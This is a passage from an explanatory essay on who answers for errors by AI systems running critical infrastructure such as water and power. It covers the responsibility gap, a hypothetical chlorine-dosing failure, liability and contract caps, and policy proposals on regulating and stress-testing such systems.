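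4. In those cases nobody is responsible. Society has to stop using such machines or accept a "responsibility gap".

Robert Sparrow's argument about unpredictable weapons rests on the same idea. The usual reply is that people remain answerable for deciding to use a machine they couldn't predict. A water company, for example, can foresee that its software will make mistakes, even if it can't foresee every one. Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, argued in 2015 that a gap in responsibility is not inevitable, because people choose how to design such machines, whether to release them and who will answer for them.

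Past accidents give this reply some support. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four employees of the company that managed the airspace over Überlingen, three of them managers. They hadn't foreseen that collision, but they were responsible for how the company staffed and equipped the control room that night.

Blame can also fall on the person nearest the accident. After the fatal Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided that the company wasn't criminally liable, but the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

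### Three companies and one wrong dose

Suppose a water company buys software that sets its chlorine dose. The vendor built it on a prediction model from another company, the developer. The developer then updates the model. After a storm, the new version treats a sudden drop in chlorine as a sensor fault and doesn't raise the dose. Three hundred people fall ill. An independent shut-off would have stopped the water, but staff had disabled it after several false alarms.

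The developer changed a model that was running a water plant, the vendor let the change through without testing it, and the water company switched off its protection. Someone could have criticised each of these choices the day before. Matthias could point out that nobody wrote a rule telling the software to ignore the drop, and that nobody could have predicted it would, but that doesn't excuse the developer, the vendor or the water company.

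Now suppose that all three were careful. The vendor tested the update on records of 50 storms, and the water company tested the shut-off every month, but the shut-off jammed that night. Perhaps nobody deserves blame. The same thing happens when a well-made valve breaks, and the law has long dealt with such cases by making companies pay without proof of fault. So some accidents do leave a gap in blame, but the victims can still get compensation.

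Under the EU directive, the people who fell ill could claim from the vendor and, if its model was defective, from the developer. They could probably claim from the water company too, for supplying defective water. If several companies are liable, a victim can recover the full amount from any one of them, and the companies then divide the cost.

How the companies divide the cost of an error depends heavily on their contracts. If 300 people each receive $20,000 in compensation, the total is $6 million. A software contract might limit the vendor's liability to one year's fee, say $200,000. The water company could then recover about 3% of the cost and would have to pay the rest, although it can't retrain the model. The companies that can fix the model would have little financial reason to do so. A water company with enough bargaining power could ask for a higher limit and for notice before any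 update.

The December 2025 guidance advises operators to assign each party's role in advance, and to log the AI's actions under a separate identity so that investigators can distinguish them from a person's.

Existing legal immunity may leave some victims of AI errors with nobody to sue. In 2023 the Texas Supreme Court held that ERCOT, the state's grid operator, has sovereign immunity, which blocked lawsuits against it over the 2021 blackouts. The same immunity would probably apply if an AI system had chosen which districts to disconnect.

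### Should governments act before there is an accident?

Pendleton and colleagues say there is little time to act. They compare AI with the internet, which utilities began connecting their systems to in the 1990s. Utilities have struggled with cyber attacks ever since, because a connection that everything already depends on is hard to secure. Pendleton and colleagues propose applying established methods for managing risky technology to AI now, before reversing course becomes too costly, and they think the AI boom is strong enough to bear the expense. Their recommendations address federal and state governments as well as companies.

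An earlier article by one of the three, Kolasky's *From Code to Concrete*, is more concrete about what this could involve. He wants to map, harden and stress-test the systems that AI depends on, so that one failure doesn't spread. For a grid company, a stress test could mean cutting the link to its AI supplier's data centre for a day to see whether staff can manage. Kolasky has a commercial interest in the subject because he also works for Exiger, which sells risk-management services, but such a test would be inexpensive and informative.

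The case for lighter rules begins with AI's benefits. AEI, a free-market think tank, describes the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan as treating AI as a key defence against cyber attacks on grids and pipelines. Delaying AI does harm if it can catch intruders or detect contaminated water sooner. But the plan also describes poorly secured AI as a risk in itself.

Supporters of lighter rules also argue that existing safety law covers the danger. That is largely true for aircraft and railway signalling, where nobody may install safety-critical software without showing a regulator that it is safe. It is much less true for water plants and local power networks, where American federal law barely regulates the controller. A new AI law for every sector would fill a few gaps but duplicate some good rules. Sledjeski, in *Principles for Reducing AI Cyber Risk in Critical Infrastructure*, written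 for the research organisation MITRE, suggests how to set priorities if Congress regulates.

The strongest objection to new rules is probably their cost to small utilities. Suppose a full safety assessment of a dosing controller costs $500,000. That is 50 cents per customer for a utility with a million customers, but $250 per customer for a town with 2,000. If the town spends $100,000 a year on chemicals and the software saves 13%, as the vendor reported at Drayton Valley, the assessment would take 38 years to pay for itself. The town would either give up the software or ignore the rule. Most American water systems are small. CSET's *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, a report on a 2024 workshop, also raises the difference in resources between large and small operators.

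But small utilities also have the fewest people to notice when the software is wrong, so exempting them would remove the rule where it may be most useful. Sharing the work is a better solution. If 100 towns used the same controller and split the cost of one assessment, each would pay $5,000 and recover it in about five months. techUK expects reusable evidence to cut costs for buyers and suppliers. Each town would still have to check its own sensors and shut-offs, which a shared assessment can't cover.

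Hank Paulson, a former US treasury secretary, wants the government to provide shared cyber security, technical assistance and emergency response for operators that can't afford their own. He also proposes requiring AI developers and infrastructure operators to report the first signs of dangerous behaviour. Reporting costs a small utility far less than a safety assessment, and if one town reported a bad update, other towns could be warned before they install it.
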